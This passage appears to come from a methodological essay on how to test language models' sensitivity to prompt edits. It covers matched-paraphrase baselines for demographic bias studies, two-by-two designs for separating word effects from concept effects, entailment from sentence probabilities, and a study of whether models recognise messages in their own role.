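Yang and colleagues used five measures: the flip rate, the two divergences, and two statistics (mutual information and the phi coefficient) that measure how closely the answers before and after an edit agree. They applied these measures to four edits, three questions and two models, for a total of 120 tests, of which 5 were significant. All five were for the colourful language edit in the smaller model. After that edit, the model's answers about managing at home flipped 17 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase.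 Neither gender edit had a significant effect in either model, and the small differences went in both directions.

The 120 tests are not fully independent, because the five measures are calculated for the same edits and questions. The tests cover 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 2 of which have at least one significant result.

They also compared each edit with repeated sampling from the unchanged prompt, which is a weaker check. They drew ten answers from the original prompt and ten from the edited one, pooled the twenty, and randomly reassigned them to the two prompts 10,000 times to see how often chance alone produced a divergence as large as the one observed. The table gives the number of questions, out of three, on which each edit's divergence exceeded each baseline.

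| Edit | Above sampling noise, 8B model | Above sampling noise, 70B model | Above matched paraphrases, 8B model | Above matched paraphrases, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap gendered words | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove gendered words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add uncertainty | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Add colourful language | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Fourteen cells exceed sampling noise, but 12 of them fail the comparison with paraphrases. A study with only the sampling check would have reported many effects that rewording can also produce. Part of the drop from 14 to 2 may instead come from differences between the tests. The sampling check compares the answers themselves, while the paraphrase test uses divergences computed from next-token probabilities. It is also easier to show that two prompts give distinguishable answers than that one edit has a larger effect than another. Yang and colleagues acknowledge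 this but don't try to separate it from the effect of rewording.

A simpler baseline is to put the same irrelevant sentence in front of every prompt, in this case "A family member came with me to the appointment." On the question about managing at home, colourful language caused more flips than this sentence did, by 26 percentage points in the smaller model and 10 in the larger one. Compared with matched paraphrases, it caused 17 and 2 points more. The style edits change far more text than the added sentence, so much of their apparent effect probably comes from the amount of rewording. The gender edits did not cause more flips than even the added sentence.

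### Positive and negative controls

A test that rarely detects an effect may be insensitive. A positive control, a case where a large effect must appear, checks for this. Yang and colleagues kept the gender swap and the patient descriptions but changed the question to "Is this patient male?" Swapping the gender flipped 87 percent of the smaller model's answers and 96 percent of the larger model's, while paraphrasing flipped about 3 percent and none. All five measures were significant in both models.

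The negative control, a case where no effect should appear, was the same question with the patient's age raised by one year, for example from 28 to 29. In the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth, KL divergence, was just significant (p = 0.046). One such result is not alarming when five tests are run without correcting for multiple comparisons.

The positive control is easy to detect, however, and a test could pick up its flip rate of 87 percent but still miss the modest effects that most studies look for. To check this, they simulated effects of known size by adding random noise to the models' real log-odds. When the edit had no effect of its own, about 4 percent of tests were significant, close to the intended 5 percent. The two divergences reliably detected moderate effects, while the flip rate and the measures of agreement mostly missed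 them. The difference was greatest where nearly all answers were the same. The smaller model answered "Yes" to the question about resources in 99 of 100 cases, so even a large shift in probability hardly ever changed an answer. A new study should ideally add a positive control with a moderate effect, close to the smallest effect that would matter.

### Testing the direction of the change

The tests so far compare only sizes. A signed measure can also find consistent effects that barely alter any answer.

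Bias in Bios is a collection of professional biographies labelled by occupation and gender. Yang and colleagues took 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, and asked two Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba to say which profession each person had. They expected that turning a man's biography into a woman's would make "professor" less likely. For each biography they calculated

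Δᵢ = log-odds of "professor" after the swap − log-odds of "professor" after a matched paraphrase,

and fitted Δᵢ = β dᵢ + error, where dᵢ is +1 for a swap from male to female and −1 for a swap from female to male.

Swapping gender in both directions removes any general effect of editing. Suppose the log-odds fall by 0.8 on average in biographies changed to female and rise by 0.2 in those changed to male. Then β is half the difference between these changes, (−0.8 − 0.2)/2 = −0.5. The remaining −0.3 is common to both groups, so it cancels.

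The estimates of β were −0.52 for the model with 8 billion parameters and −0.49 for the one with 32 billion, with p-values far below one in a billion. Yet the swap flipped only 0.6 percentage points more of the smaller model's answers than a paraphrase did, and 0.7 points more of the larger model's. On a separate set of 1,724 biographies, the difference in flips for the smaller model was no longer significant (p = 0.09), while its β was similar to before, at −0.55.

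A shift of half a unit of log-odds would lower the probability of "professor" from 0.80 to 0.71. But these models' probabilities are rarely this close to even. Their log-odds have a standard deviation of 15 to 20, and at log-odds of 15 the same shift raises the probability of the other answer only from about 3 to 5 in ten million. The regression gives good evidence that gendered words shift the log-odds in the expected direction, but it doesn't show that they change many classifications, and the flip rates suggest that they change very few.

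The choice between size and direction matters as much for null results. In DiscrimEval (Tamkin et al., 2023), a model makes decisions about people by answering "Yes" or "No". Yang and colleagues used 70 of its scenarios to compare a white, 60-year-old man with 14 other profiles differing in gender, race or age. Describing the person as Black raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "Yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to take a probability from 0.50 to 0.73. But none of the 14 contrasts significantly exceeded the matched paraphrases in either model.

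But all of these tests ignored the direction of the change. Suppose "Yes" starts with a probability of 0.50 in every scenario. Changing the profile raises the log-odds by 1 each time, while paraphrasing raises them by 1 in half the scenarios and lowers them by 1 in the other half. The KL divergence is 0.12 nats in every case, so every Dᵢ is zero and the paired test finds no difference. Yet only the profile has moved the decisions consistently in one direction. Yang and colleagues left out the regression because each contrast compares a profile with one fixed reference, so there are no swaps in the opposite direction. One could still subtract the paraphrase's log-odds from the profile's in each scenario and test whether the mean differs from zero. Without such a test, the result of 0 out of 14 shows only that the changes are no larger than those from rewording, not whether they consistently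 favour one group.

They also replicated a study based on Q-Pain, a set of 50 cases about pain treatment. The original study found racial disparities in GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model. In the replication, 5 of 28 comparisons between demographic groups were significant, but in 4 of those 5, a paraphrase also significantly changed the probability of refusing treatment. This casts doubt on the disparities, but two significant effects can differ in size, so only a direct comparison can show whether changing the demographic group has a larger effect than paraphrasing.

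They used a regression to make that comparison for Black and Asian patients against white patients, in GPT-2 Large and the two Qwen3 models. None of the six results was significant against matched paraphrases, but the test could detect only disadvantage. In GPT-2 Large, the log-odds of treatment for Black patients were 0.117 higher than after a paraphrase, with a one-sided p-value of 0.999, so a test in the opposite direction would have given about 0.001. This difference could reflect race, or it could be a side effect of the paraphrases. Every edit changed the patient from white to another group, so a general effect of rewording doesn't cancel out. A two-sided test and edits in both directions would have avoided this uncertainty.

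### What a null result means

One objection to this method is that a paraphrase may change the meaning. A doctor could well take "fairly intense" to be slightly worse than "somewhat intense", and longer rewordings are more likely to change the emphasis or make a patient sound less reliable.

In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of gene measurements and asked each model for a ranked list of 20 genes, using two prompts that were meant to be equivalent. Agreement between the two lists, measured as the number of shared genes divided by the number of distinct genes across both lists, was 0.74 for GPT-5.2, 0.08 for Gemini and 1.00 for Claude. But one prompt emphasised statistical significance and the other emphasised effect size, so a model that followed the instructions closely might have had good reason to return different lists.

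Yang and colleagues accept the objection but reply that it makes their test conservative. If some paraphrases change the meaning, they also change the output more than harmless rewording would, so the edit under study needs a larger effect to reach significance. This makes a significant result more convincing and a null result less so. They therefore interpret a null result as "not distinguishable from rewording", which is a weaker claim than "no effect". With only 100 descriptions, the MedPerturb tests could also have missed small effects.

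A null result also doesn't mean that the model failed to register the edit. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model's treatment decisions changed no more after a gender swap than after a paraphrase, but when the question was about the patient's sex, the swap flipped its answer in 87 percent of cases. Nor should a null result reassure users. A model that changes 14.9 percent of its diagnoses when the patient's sex changes is unreliable whatever the cause, and the paraphrase baseline only helps explain why the diagnoses change. If the cause is general sensitivity to wording, a remedy aimed only at gender bias probably won't fix the problem.

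Which harmless change to use depends on the edit being studied. Paraphrases suit edits to ordinary prose, but for a change of message role, changing a word in the text around the message may be a better comparison, as in the study by Li and colleagues. Yang and colleagues treat their paraphrase baseline as one option among several and suggest defining a whole distribution of acceptable small edits to test against. Averaging the divergences of several paraphrases of each item is a practical step toward this, and it reduces the effect of any one unusual paraphrase on the baseline.

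### Baselines that are too easy to beat

If a baseline is too small, ordinary sensitivity to wording looks like a finding. The most common baseline with this problem is the variation between reruns of the same prompt. In Riasat's experiment, each model returned nearly the same genes in ten runs of the same prompt, so even Gemini's change between two similar wordings would look like a large and reliable effect when compared with reruns.

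Matching the length of an edit doesn't always make a baseline large enough either. Hedderich and colleagues took 500 opinion questions from a dataset by Shu and colleagues (2024) and changed only the separators and spacing in the prompt. With a newline as the separator, or with extra spaces, a model agreed with about half the statements and disagreed with the rest. With a double vertical bar, it disagreed with 92 percent and copied the bar into 23 percent of its replies. With extra spaces, 12 percent of the replies included a counterpoint beginning with "However" and "note", compared with at most 3 percent with the other separators.

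A separator is only a few characters long, but a paraphrase that changed equally few tokens would probably have moved the answers much less, so edit length is only a rough guide to how much a harmless change can move the answers. The separator's effect also has a clear direction, so a consistent shift in log-odds does not by itself show that an edit's meaning caused the shift. If adding information about a person also adds a line break, a bullet point or a label, the baseline should contain the same formatting with neutral content.

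The same problem arises when researchers compare generated texts instead of probabilities. Jiang and colleagues (2025) argued that language models have become an "Artificial Hivemind" whose answers to open-ended requests are all alike. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and measured the similarity of two answers by the cosine between their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. They treated values above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Their baseline was the similarity between answers to different prompts, which has a median of about 0.11.

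Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same prompt would score above this baseline, because they share a topic, a language and usually a format. They used the original study's data to build a stricter baseline from pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. They identified different ideas by grouping the embeddings and, separately, by having a language model label the texts without seeing the embeddings.

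| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | about 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (labels from a language model) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (groups of embeddings) | 0.72 | 32% |

In the original study, 61.2 percent of same-prompt pairs had a similarity above 0.8 under a sampling method intended to increase variety. Between a fifth and a third of pairs that express different ideas also exceed 0.8, so a similarity that high is not remarkable in itself. But the share among same-prompt pairs is two to three times as large, so part of the effect remains under the stricter baseline.

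Another of the study's measures had no baseline. Jiang and colleagues pooled 50 answers from each of 25 models and found that the 50 most similar answers came from about 8 different models, which they took as strong evidence of convergence. The number would be 1 if every model wrote only in its own distinct way. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the answers contained no trace of which model wrote them. Nobody knows what it would be for 25 independent human writers.

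The stricter baseline also has a weakness, because all its answers come from language models. If the models share a style that makes even different ideas look alike, the baseline includes that style and makes the convergence look smaller than it is. Only human answers to the same prompts could settle this. Schaeffer and colleagues crowdsourced a small set but did not use it as a baseline, because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

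## Testing a claim about a concept

Even if an edit shifts the output more than matched paraphrases do, its effect may come from a word rather than a concept. When Yang and colleagues swapped the gendered words in biographies, the log-odds of "professor" moved in the direction they had predicted. The model may connect being a woman with nursing, or it may only connect the word "she" with the word "nurse". Both explanations predict the same results for the prompts in that experiment, so choosing between them requires testing prompts for which they predict different results.

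### What a concept predicts that a word does not

Suppose a model answers questions about medical records. When asked whether a patient should avoid amoxicillin, an antibiotic from the penicillin family, it gives "Yes" a higher probability if the record says "The patient is allergic to penicillin". A model that merely reacts to the word "allergic" would do the same, so this result alone doesn't show that the model has the concept of a penicillin allergy.

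If the output depends on the concept, the shift should persist when the wording changes. It should still appear if the experimenter describes the allergy by its symptoms (penicillin gives the patient hives and makes her throat swell), spells out its definition, or writes the whole prompt in French. Invented words are especially useful because no training text can have taught the model an association with them. For example, the experimenter can define being "dorvic" to a drug as having a harmful immune reaction to it, and then describe the patient as dorvic to penicillin. If the experimenter reverses the definition, so that "dorvic" means tolerating the drug well, and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, the answer should reverse too.

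The shift should also disappear when the word remains but the concept doesn't apply, as in "The patient is not allergic to penicillin" or a joke that she is allergic to paperwork. Several such cases are better than one, because a model that fails only on the negated sentence may just handle "not" badly.

Finally, the concept should affect the right conclusions. An allergy to penicillin is a reason to avoid amoxicillin but not paracetamol. If the word "allergic" makes the model advise against every drug, the experiment has found general caution rather than the concept of an allergy.

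Another way to separate the effect of a text's words from the effect of its meaning is to shuffle the words. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, studied whether models reproduce the variety of concepts found among people. They gave models a short description of an invented person, then asked which colour the models associate with a word such as "chalk". For comparison, they replaced the description with an unrelated Wikipedia sentence of similar length, either intact or with its words shuffled. If these texts add as much variety to the answers as the descriptions do, the variety doesn't come from what the descriptions mean. Shuffling the descriptions themselves would be a more direct test, although a model may also react to the oddness of shuffled text.

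### A two-by-two design

The smallest experiment that separates the two explanations has four versions of each record:

- word and concept: "The patient is allergic to penicillin."
- concept only: "Penicillin gives the patient hives and makes her throat swell."
- word only: "The patient is not allergic to penicillin."
- neither: "The patient has often taken penicillin without any problems."

The table shows four possible patterns of results, using invented numbers. Each number is the log-odds of "Yes" to the question of whether the patient should avoid amoxicillin, where +2 means a probability of 0.88 and −2 a probability of 0.12.

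| What the output depends on | Word and concept | Concept only | Word only | Neither | Concept effect | Word effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The concept | +2 | +2 | −2 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The word | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Both, independently | +3 | +1 | −1 | −3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| One familiar phrase | +2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The concept effect is the change in log-odds from concept absent to concept present, averaged over the versions with and without the word. The word effect is the change in log-odds from word absent to word present, averaged over the versions with and without the concept. The interaction is the concept effect with the word minus the concept effect without it.

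An experiment with a single edit usually compares only "word and concept" with "neither". In three of the four rows, this comparison gives the same KL divergence, 1.52 nats, although the models behave very differently on the other two versions. The averages aren't enough either, because the concept effect of 2 in the last row comes entirely from the records that contain the word. That model recognises the allergy only in its usual phrasing.

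Real results will probably look most like the third row. They would support the claim that the concept matters more than the word, but not that the word is irrelevant. A word effect that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the word is irrelevant either. A better test is to set a limit in advance, such as a tenth of the concept effect, and check that the whole confidence interval for the word effect lies within it. Each version also needs several wordings and its own matched paraphrases.

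A model might still produce the first row from a long enough list of word associations, linking "hives" and "swell" with "avoid" just as it links "allergic" with "avoid". A test for this would keep most of the words the same but change how they relate. "Penicillin gave the patient hives" and "Penicillin cured the patient's hives" share nearly all their words, but only the first is a reason to avoid amoxicillin.

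### Which tokens carry the divergence

Before explaining a divergence, a researcher should list the tokens that contribute most to it. The Jensen-Shannon divergence works well for this because it is a sum over tokens with no negative terms, so each token has a share of the total between 0 and 100 percent. KL divergence can have negative terms, so a single token's share can be larger than 100 percent. In the earlier example, where the probability of "Yes" falls from 0.80 to 0.70, "Yes" alone would contribute more than 400 percent of the KL divergence.

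Yan and colleagues studied film recommendations by comparing models' distributions for the first token of the reply after conversations with and without hints about the user's identity. The models' vocabularies range from 33,000 to 152,000 tokens, but 20 tokens made up over 90 percent of the Jensen-Shannon divergence in the high-divergence samples that the researchers inspected. These tokens were the first pieces of film titles associated with the group hinted at, not common function words. If they had been line breaks and words like "Sure", the same divergence would have been evidence of a change in format.

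The finding applies only to samples with a high divergence, and the rest may look different. It also shows what changed but not why. For example, one of the hints was a Kwanzaa celebration. A model might then recommend films about Black culture because it has inferred something about the user, or because the conversation was already about Black culture. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't distinguish between a model representing the user's demographic group and a model continuing the topic.

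A two-by-two design could separate the effect of a conversation's topic from that of the user's identity. For example, one conversation could have a white teacher preparing a lesson on Kwanzaa, and another could have a user who mentions being Black and then asks about tax returns. The study included conversations that state the user's demographic group, but used them only to calibrate its measures.

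### Wrong instructions that worked

If a model's output depends on what an instruction means, the model should do badly when the instruction describes the wrong task. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested this on entailment, the relation between two sentences when the first being true means the second must be. They wrote more than 30 templates for presenting a pair of sentences. Some gave a proper instruction ("Are we justified in saying that...?"), some described another task ("is this a sports news?"), some included an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes, and some contained only the two sentences.

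The models had between 235 million and 175 billion parameters. In most experiments they also received labelled examples, either as training data or, for GPT-3, in the prompt. Irrelevant templates worked about as well as proper instructions for every model, regardless of the number of examples. Misleading templates lowered the performance of some models but not others.

A model given labelled examples could learn the task from them and pay little attention to the instruction, but this doesn't explain the results without examples. T0++, an 11-billion-parameter model post-trained on a large collection of tasks, scored 78 percent when the template asked whether the second sentence was grammatically correct, the same as with a proper instruction. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that followed the instruction would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7 percent.

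With 32 examples, reversing the answer words "yes" and "no" lowered the smallest model's median accuracy by 22.2 percentage points, far more than changing the kind of template did. Models often scored higher with an irrelevant question answered "yes" or "no" than with a proper instruction answered "cat" or "dog". Webson and Pavlick reject the explanation that the models simply ignored the templates, because performance differed between kinds of template and was usually much worse with no added text.

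These results are best read as evidence about older models. Even in 2021, T0++ was the only model that did significantly better with proper instructions than with every other kind of template, and it had been trained on the most instruction datasets. Some newer evidence comes from *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, in which Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave three small post-trained models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, the same pairs of sentences with prompts that emphasised entailment, contradiction or missing information. They report that the prompts changed the models' judgments in direction as well as amount.

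This suggests that the content of an instruction matters in newer models, but it isn't a replication. All the prompts were relevant to the task, and a prompt that emphasises contradiction might make the answer "contradiction" more likely through its words alone. Results from models this small also can't settle the question for the largest models of 2026. Repeating the grammar question without examples would be a simple check. If a current model follows the instruction, its score on entailment should fall to about 52.7 percent, so a high score would be evidence that it doesn't follow the instruction.

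### Recovering entailment from sentence probabilities

The best developed positive case also concerns entailment. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions about how people write, if a model has learned the exact probability of every text, those probabilities are enough to determine whether one sentence entails another, without asking the model.

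The proof begins with an unrealistically simple speaker who picks with equal probability from everything they believe. For example, a language might have only two sentences, x = "John has at least two cats" and y = "John has at least one cat". Speakers can also stop talking. A third of the speakers believe that John has no cats, a third that he has one, and a third that he has two.

Only speakers who believe there are two cats ever say x. At each step they are equally likely to say x, say y or stop, so they say "x y" and "x x" with probability 1/9 each. Over all speakers, each text has probability 1/27, or 0.037. Speakers who believe there is one cat sometimes say y twice but never say y and then x, so "y y" has probability 0.120 and "y x" only 0.037. The general theorem is that x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx). If x does not entail y, some belief makes x true and y false, and speakers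 with that belief may repeat x but will never add y.

Real people don't choose true sentences at random. The second theorem therefore assumes speakers who follow the principles of Paul Grice, a philosopher of language, and try to be informative without saying too much. The probability that such a speaker says y after x is proportional to

exp(α × information that y adds after x − cost of y),

where the cost might be the sentence's length and α is a positive number that sets the weight of information. The listener is assumed to absorb everything at once, so a sentence that follows from what the speaker has already said adds no information. If $ marks the end of a text, the test is

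score(x, y) = ln [p(xy) / p(x$)] − ln [p(yy) / p(y$)].

The first term compares saying y after x with stopping after x. If x entails y, then y adds no information, and this ratio depends only on costs. The second term makes the same comparison after y, where repeating y never adds information. So when x entails y, the costs cancel and the score is zero. According to a later correction, the score can also be zero when y nearly contradicts x.

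The theorem requires exact probabilities, which nobody has. Merrill and colleagues estimate that counting sentences in a corpus of about 10 billion, roughly the training data of GPT-3, would be enough to test four-word sentences. Ten-word sentences would need a corpus about 10 million times as large. A language model can estimate the probabilities of sentences it has never seen, but the test relies on texts that contain the same sentence twice. Such texts are rare, so training does little to make those estimates accurate. In a simulation with three possible worlds, seven utterances and speakers who followed the assumptions, even a simple model that predicted from short word sequences distinguished entailed pairs from other pairs better than chance.

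*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) then applied the test to real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using pairs of sentences that people had labelled. The score separated entailed pairs from the others better than chance and better than a baseline based on length. It was generally more accurate in models that predicted text better. According to the theory, people rarely state what they have already implied, so entailed sentences should be improbable continuations. But in the models they were more probable than other continuations, so the theoretical rule, applied unchanged, would have done worse than guessing.

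The likely reason is that people repeat themselves more than the theory allows. In six collections of text, including Wikipedia, news and restaurant reviews, between 0.24 and 1.88 percent of sentences followed from the five sentences before them. A cautious estimate under the theory's assumptions puts the rate below about 0.005 percent. In 44 percent of the sentences that followed from earlier ones, the writer was repeating something, and in 36 percent the writer was summarising or drawing a conclusion, as when a long complaint about oysters ends with "Fairly disappointed in the oysters."

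The researchers tried to repair the theory by supposing that people repeat themselves in case the listener misses something. Repeating the first sentence several times in the test should then have restored the predicted direction, but it didn't. A model of speakers who explain their conclusions fits the reversed direction better, but it doesn't predict where the reversal occurs. For sentences that differ in "and" and "or", the original rule worked better than the reversed one. The researchers also leave open the possibility that the reversal comes from errors in the language models' probabilities rather than from human writing.

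So sentence probabilities contain information about entailment, but researchers needed human labels to find out how to interpret it. It is less clear that the models respond to entailment itself, because a sentence that follows from another usually shares words and a topic with it, and a baseline for length doesn't control for that. The sets built around a single construction, such as active and passive sentences, come closer to the two-by-two design because their wording varies less, and those are the sets where the direction of the effect was inconsistent.

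### Meaning as a distribution over continuations

Another approach uses no theory of speakers and compares the model's predictions of what comes next. *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models* (Liu, Trager and colleagues, 2023) defines the meaning of a text, for a given model, as the scores the model assigns to all possible continuations of the text. Two texts have the same meaning for the model if every continuation gets the same score after both.

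The score M(t | u) of a continuation t after a text u is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which keeps long continuations from scoring low merely because they are long. To compare texts u and v, the researchers sample 20 continuations of each, up to 20 tokens long, compute the score of all 40 after both texts, and average the differences:

d(u, v) = average of |ln M(t | u) − ln M(t | v)|.

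They consider the next-token distribution alone a very incomplete representation of meaning, because a word like "The" is a likely continuation of almost any sentence. Their results support this. On seven sets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, the distances computed with Falcon-7B, a base model, had an average rank correlation of 0.66 with the ratings, while comparing next-token distributions gave only 0.22. The correlation was 0.49 for distances computed with GPT-2 and 0.67 for those computed with a 33-billion-parameter Llama model.

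Many relations between meanings have a direction, which a distance cannot capture because it is the same both ways. Every poodle is a dog, so "dog" should fit nearly everywhere that "poodle" does, and in other places too. Liu and colleagues tested this by comparing how well two words fit the same passages. Depending on the model, they identified the more general word 12.7 to 18.1 percentage points more often than chance. A similar test on pairs of sentences did better than chance at identifying which sentence entails the other. It also did better than comparing how probable each sentence is after the other.

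However, continuations reflect more than meaning in the ordinary sense. "He died" and "He kicked the bucket" report the same fact, but their continuations will probably differ in tone. The correlation with human ratings doesn't fully separate meaning from wording either, since similar sentences often share words. Using continuation distance as the outcome measure in a two-by-two design would show how much of the distance remains when the wording changes but the concept stays the same.

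### What success leaves open

Some critics hold that no result of this kind can show that a model has learned meaning. According to Merrill and colleagues, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning even in principle, because text is only form, while meaning relates language to something outside it. In Liu and colleagues' account, that something is the speaker's communicative intent.

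Potts (2020) and Michael (2020) replied that text depends on what its writers intended. People try to be truthful and informative, which affects which sentences occur together, so a model that learns these patterns may also learn about what the sentences mean. The entailment theorem makes this reply precise, and the 2024 experiments give it some empirical support. But the theorem also changes what has to be learned. It uses an inferentialist sense of meaning, in which a sentence's meaning lies in what follows from it, while Bender and Koller ask what connects the sentence to the world.

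Entailment alone cannot supply this connection. In the proof, a sentence stands for the set of possible worlds in which it is true, and x entails y if x's set lies within y's. If we relabel the worlds so that John has dogs wherever he had cats, every set still lies within the same sets, so all the entailments are unchanged. A model could therefore have learned every inference about cats without anything in those inferences determining that they are about cats.

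Training on images might supply part of the connection, and an argument about models trained only on text doesn't apply to models also trained on images. Liu and colleagues also applied their method to LLaVA, a model that accepts both images and text, and found that the distances between images and captions agreed fairly well with human ratings of their similarity. In the allergy example, a photograph of a medical alert bracelet could also convey the concept without the word. If the photograph changed the model's answer as the written versions do, the concept would generalise further, although critics could still ask whether matching images to text amounts to meaning.

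A model that passes all these tests has a concept in a functional sense. Its output changes in a stable way with a meaning, across wordings chosen to have little else in common, and the change affects the right conclusions. The tests don't show how the model represents the concept, because a single internal feature and a large collection of separate associations could produce the same outputs on every prompt tested. Researchers should therefore report the range of cases they tested along with the claim. For the allergy example, a researcher could report that the model's advice about amoxicillin changed by a similar amount across ten wordings, two languages and an invented word, that it did not change when the prompt contained "allergic" but described no allergy, and that advice about paracetamol stayed the same.

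## Testing a claim about identity

Li and colleagues tested whether models treat some text as their own. They gave 25 open-weight models from 14 developers the same texts in the User role, the System role and the model's own role, Assistant. Any difference in the output must come from how the chat template marks the message.

The texts are 150 neutral descriptions, each about 50 to 65 tokens long, for example of a ledger page with three entries. The model under test need not have written them. An answer that it wrote one is based on the label and may well be literally false. The experiment therefore tests the source that a conversation assigns to a text, not who wrote it. The researchers defend this choice by arguing that the conversation is the only record a deployed model has of what it wrote.

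### Two levels of a functional self

Li and colleagues use "functional self" to mean the ability to tell material from one's own role apart from material from other sources. They divide this ability into two levels, following a distinction in biology. Nearly all animals process sensations they cause themselves differently from other sensations. A singing cricket, for instance, suppresses its response to its own chirps. Far fewer animals recognise themselves in a mirror.

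The lower level in a language model is the *self-index*, a difference in the model's internal states that distinguishes messages in its own role from other messages. The higher level is *self-reference*, the ability to recognise those messages as its own.

To look for a self-index, the researchers compared the internal states that the same text produces in the three roles. Let D(US) be the distance between the User and System versions at some layer, and define D(AU) and D(AS) in the same way for the Assistant version. Then

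R(A) = D(US) / ½[D(AU) + D(AS)].

R(A) is small when the User and System versions are close together and the Assistant version is far from both. If D(US) is 1 and the other two distances are 4, R(A) is 0.25, while the same ratio for the User role is 1.6. A layer carries the index if R(A) is the smallest of the three ratios in at least 80 percent of 75 test texts. A model has a self-index if at least one layer beyond the first third of its depth carries the index, either across the message or at the last token of the prompt, where the answer begins.

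A role label could pass this criterion even if it shifted the internal state only a tiny amount, as long as the shift was in the same direction every time. The output distributions help because they show how much the shift affects the model's predictions.

### What to compare the divergence with

The researchers ran each text through the model in all three roles. At each position of the message, they removed control tokens such as end-of-turn markers from the predictions, since these could differ between roles for trivial reasons, and renormalised the remaining probabilities. They then computed the KL divergence between the predictions.

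A positive divergence between the Assistant and User versions is expected, as with any edit. Two other comparisons are more informative. The first divides that divergence by the divergence between the User and System versions, to test whether the model's own role is special or any change of role has the same effect. The researchers calculated two such ratios for each model, one for Assistant against User and one for Assistant against System, and cautiously kept the smaller. The second comparison keeps the text as a User message and changes one ordinary word in the sentence that introduces it, for example from "the hospital's record" to "the school's record". The researchers used 32 such word pairs.

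| Level reached | Models | Own role, relative to the two external roles | External roles, relative to an ordinary word | Ordinary word, relative to own role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12 | 0.46 | 2.9 | 81% |
| Self-index only | 6 | 1.3 | 1.2 | not stated |
| Self-index and self-reference | 7 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 8% |

Each figure is the median over the models in a group. In the recognising models, moving a message into the model's own role changes the predictions about five times as much as moving it between the two external roles. Changing an ordinary word has only 8 percent of the effect of moving the message into the model's own role. In the models with neither level, changing a word affects the predictions almost as much as changing the role, and the Assistant role is closer to one of the external roles than those roles are to each other.

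In the recognising models, the own role has about 5.1 times the effect of an external role, which has about 2.4 times the effect of a word. Multiplying these ratios gives about 12, so a word has about one twelfth, or 8 percent, of the effect of the own role. (For the models with neither level, the same calculation gives 75 percent instead of 81, because medians do not multiply exactly.) The effect of the own role relative to external roles rises with the level a model reaches, with a rank correlation of 0.68, but the effect of external roles relative to words has no clear relation to that level.

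A study that reported only the word comparison would not have shown this. Even in a model with neither level, changing the role has a somewhat larger effect than changing the word, and readers could easily mistake that for a sign of a self.

The divergences are not independent evidence of an index, however, because they mostly measure the same internal difference as R(A), but from the output probabilities. Since the KL divergence for a small change is roughly quadratic in the displacement of the last hidden state, the ratio in the third column should be about 1/R(A)², with R(A) taken at the last layer. The 25 models fall in almost the same order on both quantities, with a correlation of 0.94. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the ratio against 1/R(A) is 1.57, and the 95 percent interval, from 1.25 to 2.13, includes the predicted 2. The divergences are still useful to someone who can see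 a model's probabilities but not its internal states.

The difference between an Assistant message and an external one also lasts throughout the message. In Qwen3.8-27B, a model from Alibaba, 99 percent of the difference in the first third of the message remains in the last third. Over the same stretch, the difference between the User and System versions falls to 50 percent, and the difference from an ordinary word falls to 39 percent.

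### From a mark to recognition

To test self-reference, Li and colleagues asked each model who wrote the message before the question: "you (the AI assistant)", the user or the system. They varied the order of the options. They counted a model as recognising its own messages if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for messages in its own role than for messages in either the user or the system role.

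Seven of the 25 models passed, most of them only after written reasoning. All seven are among the 13 with a self-index. If passing were unrelated to having a self-index, the chance of all seven having one would be 0.004. But this figure is calculated as if the models were independent, and the seven include two closely related models from OpenAI and two from Alibaba, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks.

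The word "recognise" also covers very different results. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered "you" for 97 percent of the messages in its own role and for none of the others. LG's EXAONE-4.0.1-32B also passed, although it denied writing most of the messages in its own role. It answered "you" for 17 percent of them and for 5 percent of the others.

Six models have a self-index but don't recognise their own messages. The clearest case is Zhipu AI's GLM-4.6V-Flash, which carries the index at all 40 of its layers. When it answers without reasoning, it gives "you" a probability of 0.55 for messages in its own role and up to 0.54 for messages in other roles. With reasoning, it hardly ever answers "you". A large divergence between roles therefore does not show that a model can say which messages are its own.

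The absence of a divergence is no more reliable as evidence. In the main experiment, the message under test opens the conversation, which is unusual for an Assistant message. The researchers therefore also tested 17 models with a more natural order, in which the message responds to a user's request. In the first order, Google's Gemma 4 31B has no self-index and doesn't recognise its messages, but in the natural order it does recognise them. Its index then appears at 40 of 60 layers, but only at the point where the answer begins, not on the message itself. The researchers computed the divergence on the message, so it cannot detect this kind of index.

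Because Gemma changed category, the result "13 of 25 models" is also specific to a particular arrangement of messages. In the natural order, five of the 17 models recognised their messages, and again all five had an index.

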